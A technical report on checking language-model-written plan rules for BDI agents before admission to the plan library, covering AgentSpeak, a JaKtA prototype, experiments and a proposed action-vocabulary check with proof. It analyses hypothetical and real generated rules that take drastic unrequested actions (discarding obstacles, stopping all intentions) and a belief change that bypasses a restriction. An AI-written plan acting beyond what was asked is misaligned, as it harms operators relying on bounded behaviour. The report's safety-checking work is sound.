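# Vetting language-model-generated plans before they enter a BDI agent's plan library

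## BDI agents and their plan libraries

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that holds beliefs about its surroundings, adopts goals, and commits to plans for reaching them. It normally picks these plans from a plan library that a programmer wrote before the agent started, rather than generating them itself, so the library's quality depends mostly on the programmer's judgement. When the agent has no plan for a goal, some recent systems request one from a language model and add the reply to the library while the agent runs. A symbolic check, a test that an ordinary program can run on the plan's text, might catch some of the faults a careful programmer would have caught. Which faults it can catch depends on how the agent chooses and runs its plans.

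### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The BDI model grew out of Michael Bratman's philosophical work on practical reasoning in the 1980s. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, made the engineering case for it using an air-traffic management system, then under test at Sydney airport, that estimated arrival times, put incoming aircraft in order and issued instructions to pilots. Such a system gets wind readings only from some aircraft, at some times and places, so it has to store information about the world and keep it up to date. This stored information makes up its beliefs. The system also has several objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while keeping runway throughput high, and it may not be able to achieve them all. These objectives are its desires, which this report mostly calls goals.

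The need for intentions is harder to justify. The wind can shift while the system is computing a landing sequence, or while the aircraft are flying it. If the system recomputed the sequence after every change, it would spend its time computing, and each new sequence could be out of date by the time it was ready. If it always carried out its first sequence, it would sometimes direct aircraft based on a wind that had since dropped. Rao and Georgeff therefore recorded the chosen course of action as a separate part of the agent's state, its intentions, and had the agent reconsider them only when something significant changed. The lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* quote Bratman's example of a basketball game. A desire to play this afternoon has to compete with other desires, whereas an intention to play settles the matter, and the person normally goes and plays.

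Commitment saves effort because the agent does not ordinarily reconsider its plan at each step, but this also means it can keep following a bad plan. How readily an agent drops an intention depends on its design. Rao and Georgeff describe a "blindly committed" agent, which rejects any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments, and an "open-minded" one, which drops an intention when either its beliefs or its desires no longer support it.

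### Plan rules

AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, is the standard language for writing BDI plans. He distilled it from the Procedural Reasoning System, an architecture that Georgeff and Lansky had published in 1987. Jason (in Java) and JaKtA (in Kotlin) are implementations. An AgentSpeak program consists of some initial beliefs and a set of plan rules, each of this form:

```
trigger : context <- step1; step2; ...; stepN.
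```

The trigger is the event the rule handles, the context is a list of conditions on the agent's beliefs, and the body, after the arrow, lists the steps to carry out.

A small robot makes the notation concrete. It comes from a 2025 paper by Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, and lives on a simulated two-dimensional grid. It acts through `move(Dir)`, where `Dir` is one of the eight compass directions or `here`, which means staying put. It perceives only the cells around it, as beliefs such as `free(north)`, `obstacle(south)` and `there_is(box, north_east)`. Words that begin with a capital letter are variables. One of the rules for reaching an object is

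```
+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, Dir) <- move(Dir).
```

The exclamation mark denotes an achievement goal, something to bring about, and the plus sign denotes that the agent has acquired it. So when the robot acquires the goal of reaching an object and believes the object is in direction `Dir`, it may move that way. A second rule, with the context `there_is(Obj, here)`, has an empty body because the robot has already arrived. A third rule, with the context `not there_is(Obj, _)`, applies when the object is nowhere in view. Its body is `?random_free_dir(Dir); move(Dir); !reach(Obj)`, so the robot finds a free direction, moves, and tries again. The question mark denotes a test goal, a request for information. The agent looks for a matching belief or, if there is none, a rule that can supply the answer.

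A rule's body can also add or delete beliefs. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of AgentSpeak in which each belief is labelled with its source: perception, another agent, or the agent itself. A rule's context can require a particular source, so that the rule applies only to something the robot has seen, for example. If the programmer omits the label, the context accepts a belief from any source, so one rule's body can create the belief that another rule's context tests for.

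A BDI interpreter doesn't use the meaning of goal and action names. Ciatto and colleagues point out that a goal in a BDI program is often just a mnemonic for an event, and an action is a mnemonic for a low-level software or hardware routine, with no statement of when the routine can run or what it changes. The interpreter just matches the word `reach` in `reach(home)`, even though a programmer reads the goal as "end up where home is".

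### One turn of the reasoning cycle

Suppose that the robot acquires the goal `reach(home)` while home is out of sight and the cells to the north and west are free. Vieira and colleagues define what happens next as a sequence of small transitions. The interpreter deals with an incoming message, if there is one, and then takes a single event from those waiting, here `+!reach(home)`. It collects the *relevant* rules, the ones whose trigger matches the event:

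```
RelPlans(ps, te) = { (p, θ) | p ∈ ps and {te} ⊨ TrEv(p)θ }
```

Here `ps` is the plan library, `te` is the event and `TrEv(p)` is the trigger of rule `p`. `θ` is a substitution, an assignment of values to variables that makes the trigger fit the event. The triggers of all three `reach` rules fit the event with `Obj = home`.

From these the interpreter keeps the *applicable* rules, whose contexts follow from the current beliefs:

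```
AppPlans(bs, R) = { (p, θ′∘θ) | (p, θ) ∈ R and bs ⊨ Ctxt(p)θθ′ }
```

`bs` is the set of beliefs, `R` the set of relevant rules, `Ctxt(p)` the context of `p`, and `θ′` fills in variables that the trigger left open. A negated condition counts as true whenever the beliefs do not support the statement it negates. `not there_is(home, _)` therefore holds because the robot has not perceived home, and only the exploring rule remains.

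If several rules had survived, the programmer's selection function would have picked one. Several rules survive in this library when the robot starts in home's cell, because both the rule with the empty body and the moving rule, with `Dir = here`, are applicable. Either choice is harmless here, but the cycle does not guarantee that for other libraries.

The chosen rule becomes part of an intention, which is a stack of partly finished rules. An external event starts a new intention, while a subgoal puts its rule on top of the intention that raised it. The interpreter then picks one intention and executes one step of the topmost rule's body. An agent with several intentions can therefore interleave them, and Meneguzzi and de Silva (2013) warn in *Planning in BDI agents* that an action in one plan may then destroy the conditions that another plan needs.

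For the robot, the first step is `?random_free_dir(Dir)`. No belief matches it, so the interpreter turns it into a new event and suspends the intention. A fourth rule in Ciatto and colleagues' library handles this event. Its context requires a free direction other than `here`, and its body is empty because the rule only has to find a value for `Dir`. Suppose the value is `west`. The intention resumes, the robot moves west, and the last step raises `!reach(home)` again. The interpreter applies the same tests with updated beliefs. If home now lies to the north, the moving rule applies. The robot steps north, and the interpreter removes the finished rules from the stack until the intention is gone.

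The interpreter never tested whether the robot was at home. It treats a goal as achieved once the plan body has run to its end, which is usually what the programmer meant. But Meneguzzi and de Silva point out that an agent can execute a plan successfully and still miss its goal, a "silent failure".

### Why programmers wrote the library by hand

BDI agents use prewritten plans partly because selecting one is fast. Matching triggers and testing contexts takes very little computation compared with assembling a plan from individual actions, and Vieira and colleagues doubted that algorithms for assembling plans could keep up in systems with tight real-time constraints. Prewritten plans also make the agent's behavior easier to predict. A programmer who has had to foresee each situation has a fair idea of what the agent will do in it, and Ciatto and colleagues consider this a benefit of the traditional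 approach.

When no rule fits an event, the interpreter in the formal semantics discards the event and may also have to discard the intention behind it. Working interpreters start a failure mechanism instead. Jason, for example, can try other applicable rules for the same goal, but someone must have written those rules, and the goal fails once they run out. Without a rule for `reach(home)`, the robot cannot pursue that goal at all, even if home is in the next cell and a single `move` would get it there.

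Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, calls writing enough rules tedious and highly error-prone, and adds that it may not be feasible in an environment with many possible states. A single mistake can cause unwanted behaviour that is difficult to trace. Hand-written libraries are therefore not a gold standard of correctness, although the person who wrote them knew what the agent was for.

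The standard interpreter also does not look ahead, and adding rules does not fully remove this limitation. Meneguzzi and de Silva give the example of an agent that arranges a holiday and books the cheapest flight. Each rule works as intended, but the flight lands at a remote airport, the taxi to the hotel is expensive, and too little money remains for the room. They say looking ahead is most useful when steps use up important resources, take a long time, have undesirable side effects or cannot be reversed.

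Researchers have long tried to spare programmers some of this work. They first attached classical planners to BDI agents. Now Ciatto and colleagues use a plan generation procedure, a component that prompts a language model for plan rules and parses its reply.

### Three places for a check

AgentSpeak agents could accept plans from outside sources before language models came along. In the semantics of Vieira and colleagues, agents can send each other plan rules in "tell-how" messages and ask each other to delete rules with "untell-how". A programmer-defined Boolean function, `SocAcc`, determines whether a message is acceptable, given its sender, type and content. Their examples mostly concern the sender: whether it is a relevant source of information, or has enough authority to give orders. Checking the sender does little to filter rules from a language model, since the same model may send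 both good and bad rules, so the check has to examine the rule itself.

An agent can check a rule before adding it to the library. This admission check can use the full text of the new rule and of every other rule, and it happens before the agent has acted on the new rule. But the rule's variables are still open, so to be sure of the rule, the check must cover every object and direction to which it might later apply, under beliefs that the agent does not yet hold. A faulty rule that passes the check also stays available for later goals.

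At selection, the agent already checks rules with the context test, which uses actual beliefs and variables that mostly have values by then. But when a language model writes a rule, it writes the context as well as the body, so the interpreter does not test for any condition the model omits. Protection that does not depend on the rule's author has to come from elsewhere, such as a selection function that refuses certain candidates. Propice-plan, a 1999 system that Meneguzzi and de Silva describe, went further by passing the applicable rules to an "anticipation module", which simulated their outcomes and returned one predicted to run without failure.

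The last place to check a plan is during execution, before or after each step. By then, every value in the next action is known and the agent's beliefs are as current as they can be. The example interpreter in Meneguzzi and de Silva includes a simple test that lets an action take effect only if its stated precondition follows from the agent's beliefs. This test stops actions that cannot work, but not actions that can work and should not be taken. A check after a step can detect an unwanted result only once it has occurred, and halting the plan then does not undo the steps already taken.

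### The discard plan

A robot that can only move gives a check little to find. The following pieces are therefore inventions for the sake of illustration and do not appear in the paper by Ciatto and colleagues. The robot gets a second action, `discard(X)`, which throws object `X` away, and two more kinds of belief: `blocked_by(X, Dir)`, meaning that object `X` stands in the way in direction `Dir`, and `waste(X)`, meaning that `X` is rubbish. Its programmer has also written one rule that uses the new action:

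```
+!tidy(X) : waste(X) <- discard(X).
```

Asked to tidy an object, the robot discards it, provided that it believes the object to be waste. Now suppose that a language model proposes this rule for the library:

```
+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, Dir) & blocked_by(X, Dir) <- discard(X); move(Dir).
```

In the discard plan, when the robot has to reach an object and something blocks the way, the robot discards the obstacle and moves. Each of the checks that follow will be tried on this plan.

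## How a language model writes plans for a BDI agent

Ciatto and colleagues designed a plan generation procedure for AgentSpeak agents that could add a rule like the discard plan to a plan library. Given a goal `G`, the procedure sends a language model a description of the agent and the goal, then extracts plan rules from the reply. At least one rule must handle the event `+G`. The agent then adds the rules to its library.

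The team built a prototype in JaKtA. One of its members, Riccardo Battistini (2025), documented the program in a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, and included the full prompt and several unedited replies. The paper specifies what generated rules should look like. The thesis shows more clearly which of these requirements the program enforces and which it only gives the model as instructions.

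### When the agent calls the model

Ciatto and colleagues describe two ways to trigger the procedure. In the on-demand version, a programmer can put a built-in action, `generate_plan(E)`, in the body of any rule. The action runs the procedure for event `E`, and the agent handles a failure like that of any other action. The programmer therefore chooses which goals get generated plans, and Battistini points out that anyone who reads the library can see in advance which goals these are. This set of goals can grow, though, because a generated rule can also call the model. The model may use any action the agent knows, including `generate_plan`.

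In the reactive version, the agent calls the model when it would otherwise have to give up. Every agent starts with one extra rule:

```
-G : missing_plan_for(G) <- generate_plan(G); G.
```

The minus sign means that the goal has failed. If it failed because the agent lacked a plan, the agent generates one and pursues the goal again.

The paper and the thesis define a missing plan differently. In the paper, the agent calls the model when it has no *applicable* rule, even if rules for the goal exist but their contexts are false. The program Battistini describes calls the model only when the library has no *relevant* rule. If relevant rules exist but none applies, the program only logs which conditions failed.

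This difference matters for safety. If someone asks the robot to tidy a box that it does not believe to be waste, the hand-written `tidy` rule is relevant but not applicable. Under the paper's definition, the robot would then request another `tidy` rule from the model, which might supply one for the case the programmer had excluded. In Battistini's program, the goal fails instead. A programmer may write a narrow context to rule out other cases or because those cases never came to mind, and the interpreter cannot distinguish the two reasons.

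Battistini also outlines a proactive version, in which a background intention looks for goals that have no rules and generates plans before the agent needs them. He warns of a race condition, in which another intention may fail because it needs a rule that the background intention has not yet produced.

The agent has to wait for the language model's reply whichever trigger it uses. In Battistini's experiments, the wait averaged about 1.5 seconds and reached a maximum of 6.1 seconds. Ciatto and colleagues advise suspending only the intention that needs the plan, so that the agent can keep reacting to other events. An admission check could run during the same pause. A one-second check would lengthen a pause the design already allows for, and with proactive generation it might cause no delay.

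### What the prompt contains

A language model needs an explanation of the names in a BDI program to write a useful plan, although the interpreter can run the program without one. Ciatto and colleagues therefore put two kinds of material in the prompt. The first describes the agent at that moment: the goal and its intended meaning; the goals, beliefs and actions the agent could use; and its current beliefs and goals. The second is the same in every call and explains what a BDI agent is, how to read and write plan rules, what the answer should contain, and how to plan (for example, by breaking the task into smaller ones).

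The prompt separates "admissible" beliefs, which the agent might have at some point, from its actual beliefs. For the grid robot, `obstacle(Direction)` is an admissible belief and `obstacle(south)` is an actual one. The model can therefore write a rule for an obstacle to the north even if the way north is currently clear.

Programmers have to supply the meanings as short descriptions attached to the names in the agent's code. Ciatto and colleagues reject automatic descriptions because they might not match the programmer's intent. The wording needs care because descriptions of the same goal can differ. Battistini describes `reach(Object)` as getting the object into the agent's position, and adds the corresponding belief, `there_is(Object, here)`. Ciatto and colleagues' sample description only requires the agent to perceive the object in its surroundings. A robot that stopped as soon as home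 came into view would satisfy their description but not Battistini's. The interpreter uses neither description, so nothing in the program would reveal the mismatch.

Descriptions of actions are just as brief. The grid robot's list has `move(Direction)`, which moves the robot in the given direction, and `getDirectionToMove(Direction)`, which finds a direction free of obstacles. The list also has four general-purpose actions that make the agent fail its current intention, stop, pause or sleep. These entries describe what each action does, but not when the agent should avoid using it. A programmer can add those restrictions in the "remarks", a separate part of the prompt for further constraints and suggestions.

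Without a remark, the model is unlikely to discover them. The prompt template that Battistini prints shows only the triggers of the agent's existing rules, without their contexts and bodies. For the robot of the discard plan, this template would show the model the goal `tidy(X)` and the action `discard(X)`. It would leave out the condition `waste(X)`, the only place in the program where the programmer recorded that the robot should discard only rubbish.

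### The reply and the four constraints

Ciatto and colleagues ask for the reply in a format resembling YAML, a plain-text notation that is common in configuration files. They expect models, especially small ones, to handle it better than AgentSpeak, and an ordinary parser can still read it. In this format the discard plan looks like this:

```
EVENT: achieve reach(Obj)
CONDITIONS:
  - there_is(Obj, Dir)
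  - blocked_by(X, Dir)
OPERATIONS:
  - execute discard(X)
  - execute move(Dir)
```

The word before each operation determines its type. `execute` marks an action, `achieve` marks a subgoal, and `add`, `remove` and `update` mark changes to the agent's beliefs.

The paper sets four constraints on the generated rules:

- **C1.** No two of them may have both the same trigger and the same context.
- **C2.** Their contexts and bodies should refer to goals and beliefs that the agent already knows, if these help it pursue the goal.
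- **C3.** They may also refer to new goals and beliefs.
- **C4.** Their bodies must not refer to actions that the agent does not know.

C3 and C4 differ because an action needs a routine that moves a motor or calls software, and a programmer must have provided that routine. A new goal needs only a rule to handle it, and the model can write that rule as well.

Ciatto and colleagues illustrate this with the four rules that the robot used to get home. They offer them as what a good procedure would generate, not as the logged output of a model. `p1` does nothing because the object is already in the robot's cell, `p2` moves towards an object in view, and `p3` explores and tries again when the object is out of view. The last rule, `p4`, supplies the free direction that `p3` asks for:

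```
+?random_free_dir(Dir) : free(Dir) & Dir \= here.
```

The first call to the procedure, for `reach(home)`, returns `p1`, `p2` and `p3`. `p1` and `p2` combine names that the agent already had. `p3` contains an invented goal, `?random_free_dir(Dir)`, for which the library has no rule, so the agent calls the procedure again and receives `p4`. In principle the agent could build a hierarchy of plans this way, with each call providing rules or plans that the previous call's output needs.

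This makes admission checks harder. When the model proposes `p3`, `p4` does not exist yet, so a check can establish only that part of the plan is still undefined. If the second reply contained a rule that discarded objects to free a direction, `p3` would use that rule even though its own text had not changed.

The prototype's version of this mechanism is more limited because it generates plans only for achievement goals. The prompt's instructions include no keyword for test goals like `?random_free_dir`, so the step from `p3` to `p4` could not happen in it as written. Instead, the robot gets a ready-made action for finding a free direction. Invented achievement goals can still trigger a second call to the procedure, but only eight of the 360 runs in Battistini's experiments involved more than one call (nine calls in one case), and none of the eight produced plans that got the robot home.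 When models invented useful subgoals, they usually supplied the rules for them in the same reply. GPT-4.1, for instance, split the task into `reach(X)`, `explore_for(X)` and `approach(X, D)` and wrote rules for all three.

### What the program enforces

A parser extracts the YAML blocks from the model's reply, decodes each one as a plan or as a list of newly invented goals and beliefs, and collects any errors. Another component then merges the plans into the library. The prompt and Battistini's account of these two steps show how the prototype treats each constraint.

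| Constraint | In the prompt | In the program |
|---|---|---|
| C1, distinct contexts | No explicit instruction | A new rule overwrites an existing one with the same trigger and context |
| C2, reuse of known goals and beliefs | Lists of what the agent knows, and an instruction to reuse patterns | No test |
| C3, new goals and beliefs allowed | An instruction to list every invention and to use all of them | The program records the new names but does not test whether any rule uses them |
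| C4, no unknown actions | An instruction not to invent actions | No test before admission; an error when the agent tries to execute the step |

The last entry is partly an inference. Battistini does not mention checking a proposed rule against the agent's list of actions, but he lists "action not found" and "wrong number of arguments" among the errors that can occur during execution. If a rule's body were `discard(X); teleport(Obj)` and the robot had no `teleport` action, it would therefore throw `X` away before the error occurred.

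C2 would be difficult to enforce in any case, because someone has to judge whether a known goal "helps". The treatment of C1 may also overwrite hand-written rules, a side effect that the paper does not discuss. A reply may contain rules for goals other than the one the agent asked about, and Battistini mentions no exception for hand-written rules. If there is none, a generated rule for `tidy(X)` with the context `waste(X)` would replace the programmer's own rule, regardless of what the generated rule's body did.

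An instruction in the prompt only weakly guarantees that the model will comply. The prompt tells the model to use every goal and belief it invents, but in one of the printed replies, DeepSeek V3 declared a new goal, `explore()`, and a new belief, `visited(Location)`, and used neither in its four rules. This was harmless in itself, but the instruction about unknown actions is in the same list and is no more binding.

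A more worrying rule in the same reply covers the case where the robot is already at home. DeepSeek wrote `stop()`, which the prompt describes as stopping the agent, whereas the hand-written rule has an empty body. The two rules have much the same effect when the robot has a single goal, but with `stop()` a robot with other intentions under way would abandon them all on arriving home. DeepSeek's rule satisfies all four constraints because `stop` is a known action and takes no arguments that the model could have got wrong. It is the closest real counterpart in the printed replies to the discard plan, which reaches its target but also does something drastic that nobody asked for.

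Once a generated rule is in the library, the prototype tracks each of its steps. If a step fails, the prototype deletes the rule but leaves hand-written ones alone. Once every step has succeeded, it stops tracking the rule and treats it as executable. Battistini says this does not show that the plan achieves its goal, since the program has no way to verify that.

The discard plan would pass all of these checks. The parser can read it, and the robot knows both actions and both beliefs. At run time the robot successfully discards the obstacle and can then move because the obstacle is gone. The tracker deletes only rules whose steps fail, so it would approve the discard plan after its first successful use.

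Hand-written rules can have a context that accepts a belief only from perception, as in Battistini's own reference rules for the grid. The prototype also removes this safeguard. Its generated rules don't check the source of a belief, because the prompt doesn't instruct the model to include sources and the program cannot reliably add them afterwards. If another agent told the robot in the discard plan that a box was waste, a generated rule could not require the robot to have seen this for itself.

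### How well the plans worked

Ciatto and colleagues tested the reactive version on one task. A robot with no plans of its own had to get home on a simulated grid, and each of four models had five attempts at writing the rules. The researchers measured how often the robot got home and how often the rules used a known goal or belief in a way that did not fit its description.

| Model | Runs in which the robot got home | Misused goals per run | Misused beliefs per run |
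|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 misused a known goal once per run on average, yet its robot always got home. Gemini 2.5 Pro misused nothing but failed in four runs out of five. In this task, following the programmer's descriptions was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Misuse probably didn't prevent success because the interpreter only matches names, so a rule that uses a goal in an unintended sense still runs, and on a small grid without hazards it may well get the robot home. A successful run is thus poor evidence that the model used the goal as intended, and a check that rules use every name properly would have approved most of the plans that failed.

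Five runs per model are weak evidence for the ranking, because a model whose rules worked four times out of five would still get a perfect score about a third of the time.

Battistini's own experiment was larger and used partly different models: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He combined three versions of the prompt with three temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is) and ran each combination ten times per model. The robot started in the middle of a five-by-five grid. Home was in a corner outside its view, and three obstacles blocked the direct routes.

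The prompt made the largest difference. Without descriptions of goals, beliefs and actions, three of the models never got the robot home, and Claude succeeded in about 7% of its runs. With descriptions alone, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 63% of its runs and DeepSeek in 50%, while Claude and Gemini failed every time. When Battistini added remarks about the environment and the use of actions, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both reached 80%, Claude 66% and Gemini 11%. DeepSeek's success rate was 40% in the paper's five runs, which suggests how much results can shift with the sample and the settings.

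These figures are relevant to any symbolic check that relies on the same information. If the programmer has not written down what an action does or when to use it, the model has little to work with and the check has nothing to test the plan against.

Plans that worked also differed widely in how many steps they took, which the success rate does not measure. In successful runs on the 25-cell grid, the robot needed 38 steps on average with DeepSeek's rules, 248 with Claude's, 506 with Gemini's and 1,033 with GPT-4.1's. Battistini's hand-written rules took 33. He suggests that very general rules, which use variables instead of naming particular objects, may sometimes sacrifice efficiency. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the hand-written rules use variables throughout and were the fastest. These differences would matter if each step used fuel or carried some risk.

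DeepSeek's rules were fast but narrow. Most of them named `home` explicitly, although the prompt asked for variables where appropriate, so a later goal of reaching a box would need another call to the model. Narrow rules are easier to check before admission, because a check on a rule for `reach(home)` has only one target object to cover.

Neither experiment tested safety. The robot could only move, wait or stop, it had one goal, and the environment contained nothing it could damage. A run succeeded if the log recorded the robot's arrival, so a rule that stopped the whole agent afterwards would not have lowered the score. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well write better rules for a grid like this. That would raise the success rate, but it would not add a test of the model's reply before it enters the plan library.

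### Later work on checking generated plans

Ciatto and colleagues leave run-time validation and verification to future work, as a way to address hallucinations and inaccuracies in the model's output. Battistini points to LLM-Modulo, a framework by Subbarao Kambhampati and others in which a language model proposes candidate plans and separate, sound verifiers check them and return feedback until one passes. He thinks a BDI engine would make a good verifier because it can report in detail how a plan's execution went. But that report comes after the agent has acted. It would help the model repair a plan with a failing step, but it wouldn't reveal a problem with the discard plan, because all of that plan's steps succeed.

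Others besides the Bologna group have worked on this. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) cites another work on using language models to generate plans for abstract BDI goals. More recent projects have built or proposed checks on model-written plans, though for other kinds of agent.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives agents tasks in ordinary language and compares every plan and every executed action with a hidden formal model of the task. The formal model is written in PDDL, the standard language for stating when an action is possible and what it changes. When agents had to act step by step instead of submitting a complete plan, the success rate fell for every language model tested, to 40% at most. The language models tested included older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The comparison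 scores the agents but does not stop a bad plan from running. The same comparison could in principle vet plans before they enter a plan library, if someone wrote the formal model that BDI programs normally lack.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) avoids writing that model by hand. A language model translates the plan and a description of the task into a formal model and a specification for NuSMV, a program that checks whether every possible run of a system satisfies a given property. NuSMV's result is therefore only reliable if the language model's translation is accurate.

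At the 2026 workshop on Engineering Multi-Agent Systems, Elias Malomgré and Pieter Simoens presented an architecture called the Alignment Flywheel. According to the abstract in EMAS's *Programme*, one component proposes courses of action, a "safety oracle" assesses them, and an enforcement layer applies an explicit risk policy to the oracle's assessments. Other agents audit the oracle and can correct it without retraining the component that makes the proposals. The architecture does not prescribe what the oracle is, so it could be symbolic, but someone would still have to build one that recognises a plan like the discard plan. The architecture also acts on particular courses of action at run time, whereas a plan rule is more general, since the same rule can produce many different courses of action depending on the agent's beliefs.

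*SPA* (2026) describes the most direct parallel to an admission check. A language model writes a complete plan in a small special-purpose language, and a checker decides whether the plan is safe before an agent carries it out. The checker judges safety by the flow of information, following each step's confidentiality and integrity labels through the plan. This check would not by itself stop a robot from discarding a box, but the approach that makes it possible also applies to BDI plans. The language allows only a few kinds of step, such as reading, branching, repeating and acting, and excludes arbitrary computation from conditions and tool inputs, so the checker can reach its decision from the plan's text without running it.

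An AgentSpeak rule offers no such assurance if it can contain subgoals whose rules the model has not yet written. A BDI agent could follow *SPA*'s example and accept only rules whose subgoals the library or the same reply already covers. It would then lose some of the freedom that C3 grants, including the step from `p3` to `p4`. Judging by Battistini's eight runs with repeated calls, the prototype would have lost very little under this restriction.

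## Checking a plan's syntax and vocabulary

The Bologna prototype enforces constraint C4, the ban on unknown actions, only when the agent tries to execute a step. A vocabulary check would enforce it before the rule enters the plan library. The example below, invented for illustration, compares the rule's text with a table of the agent's actions and doesn't need a description of what those actions do.

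### The algorithm

The table has one line per action. It gives the type of each argument and states whether the argument is an input, which must have a value when the action starts, or an output, which the action fills in. The grid robot's table would include:

```
move(in direction)
getDirectionToMove(out direction)
discard(in object)
```

Existing systems already store part of this information. Battistini's program keeps a signature for each action, with its name and number of arguments, and uses it to list the actions in the prompt. *Create custom internal actions and functions*, a documentation page for the Python BDI framework SPADE-BDI, shows programmers registering each action with its number of arguments and each function with its argument types. For either system, a programmer would have to add argument types for actions and mark which arguments are inputs and which are outputs.

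With a table `A`, the check runs as follows:

```
check(reply, A):
  parse the whole reply; reject it if any part fails to parse
  for each rule with trigger T, context C and body B:
    bound := variables in T and in the non-negated beliefs of C
    for each step s of B, in order:
      if s is an action a(t1, ..., tn):
        reject unless A lists a with n arguments
        reject if any ti has the wrong type
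        reject if an input contains a variable outside bound
        add the variables in the outputs to bound
      else if s is a test goal:
        add its variables to bound
      else if s is a subgoal or a belief change:
        reject if it contains a variable outside bound
      else reject
  accept
```

The check rejects the whole reply if any rule is unreadable, because the remaining rules may depend on the one that would be dropped. Battistini's parser instead keeps whatever it can read. In the DeepSeek reply he prints, one rule stops the robot once it is at home, and the other three all end by pursuing `reach(home)` again. If the parser dropped only the stopping rule, the robot would get home and keep pursuing `reach(home)` indefinitely.

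A reply cut off at the model's length limit is harder to catch. An AgentSpeak rule ends with a full stop, so a parser can detect a missing ending, but the YAML format has no end marker. If the discard plan broke off after `execute discard(X)`, the truncated text would still parse as a complete rule, one that discards the obstacle without moving the agent. Battistini allowed 2,048 tokens and the longest reply used 553, so truncation was unlikely in his runs. He also prompts the model to end its reply with a list of the goals and beliefs it invented, and a stricter parser could treat a missing list as a sign of truncation.

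Negated conditions do not count towards `bound`. GPT-4.1's exploring rule contains the condition `not there_is(X, D)`, which holds when the robot does not see `X` in any direction, so `D` still has no value. The rule works because its first step, `getDirectionToMove(D)`, gives `D` a value. Without that step, the robot would try to execute `move(D)` with no direction.

AgentSpeak has no type declarations for variables, so the check has to infer their types. For instance, `Dir` is a direction if it appears as the second argument of `there_is`. Battistini's grid also gives the robot beliefs such as `direction(north)` and `object(home)`, which amount to type declarations. If nothing in the text indicates a variable's type, the programmer has to choose between rejecting the rule and leaving the test until run time.

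The discard plan passes. Its trigger gives `Obj` a value, and its context gives values to `Dir` and `X`. `discard` is in the table and takes one object. `X` is an object because it is the first argument of `blocked_by`. `move` takes one direction, and `Dir` is a direction.

The four replies that Battistini prints would also pass, with one possible exception. In one of Claude's rules, the context has already given `Direction` a value before `getDirectionToMove(Direction)` is called to set it. A stricter check might reject this as a mistake, although the robot got home using this reply. It is hard to say how often the check would reject a reply in practice, because Battistini's metrics count invented goals and beliefs but not invented actions.

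### A guarantee for every run

The check takes little computation and limits which actions the agent can perform in any run. Let `A` now stand for the set of actions in the table. If every rule in the library uses only actions from `A`, and the interpreter acts only by carrying out steps from rule bodies, then the agent performs only actions from `A`, whatever goals it adopts and whatever happens around it.

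A proof requires an interpreter with every transition defined. *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) defines the transitions for Gwendolen, a BDI language with rules much like AgentSpeak's. An intention in Gwendolen is a stack of rows, each holding an event, a step to carry out and values for variables. The proof is by induction on the number of transitions, with the invariant that every action named in the library, in the current set of applicable plans or in any intention belongs to `A`.

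The claim holds before any transitions. The library satisfies it by assumption, there are no applicable plans yet, and each initial intention contains one step, which adopts a goal.

Now suppose that it holds after *n* transitions. The next one must do one of the following:

- It selects, suspends, locks or drops an intention, or removes a finished row. None of these introduces a new action.
- It responds to a perception, a message, a belief change or a new goal. The rows it adds contain belief changes or placeholders, such as the marker for an event that has no plan yet.
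- It collects applicable plans or applies one of them. The steps come from a library rule or from the intention itself, so their actions are in `A`. Filling in variables changes an action's arguments but leaves its name alone.
- It attempts an action. The interpreter only ever attempts the top step of the current intention, which is in `A` by the induction hypothesis. If the attempt fails, the interpreter may add a row that records the problem, but this row contains no action.

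The claim therefore also holds after *n* + 1 transitions, and every action the agent has attempted is in `A`. This includes failed actions, which matter because they can still change the environment in Dennis's semantics.

None of Gwendolen's transitions changes the library. A generative agent has an extra transition that adds rules, and the proof extends to it as long as every new rule has passed the check. The proof holds regardless of how many rules the model writes or in what order. `p3` could pass the check before `p4` existed, because `p4` would also have to pass before the agent could use it.

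The proof also relies on each action's name appearing in the text. Ciatto and colleagues' rule for reactive generation ends with the bare variable `G`, which gets its value only at run time. That rule is safe because `G` is always a goal that has just failed. In a generated rule, a bare variable might stand for any action the interpreter can run, so the algorithm ends with `else reject`.

Checking actions early prevents half-finished plans such as `discard(X); teleport(Obj)`, in which the agent would discard `X` and then fail at the unknown action `teleport`. If `A` contains every action the agent has, the guarantee is otherwise trivial, because a JaKtA agent has no routine for an unknown action and could not perform one even without the check.

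The larger gain comes from giving generated rules a smaller set of allowed actions than hand-written ones. Suppose the robot's programmer reserves `discard` for hand-written rules. The check now rejects the discard plan. A generated rule can still clear the way with the subgoal `!tidy(X)`, but the programmer's own `tidy` rule applies only if the robot believes `X` to be waste. By the same induction, every `discard` the robot attempts comes from a rule that the programmer wrote. However, a generated rule could add the belief `waste(X)` just before it calls `!tidy(X)`, and the restriction wouldn't prevent this because a belief change is not an action. The programmer must also have identified `discard` as dangerous beforehand.

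### Order, arguments and endless plans

The guarantee limits which individual actions the agent can take, but not their order or number. The grid robot's nine moves alone can form 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) different ten-step sequences, and the guarantee permits all of them.

Arguments are only slightly more constrained. The robot's `sleep(Time)` takes a number of milliseconds, so `sleep(1000000000)` has the right number and type of arguments, but it would put the robot to sleep for more than eleven days. The table could set an upper limit, but the admission check can enforce it only when the number is written in the rule. If a variable supplies the time, the agent has to test its value just before the action.

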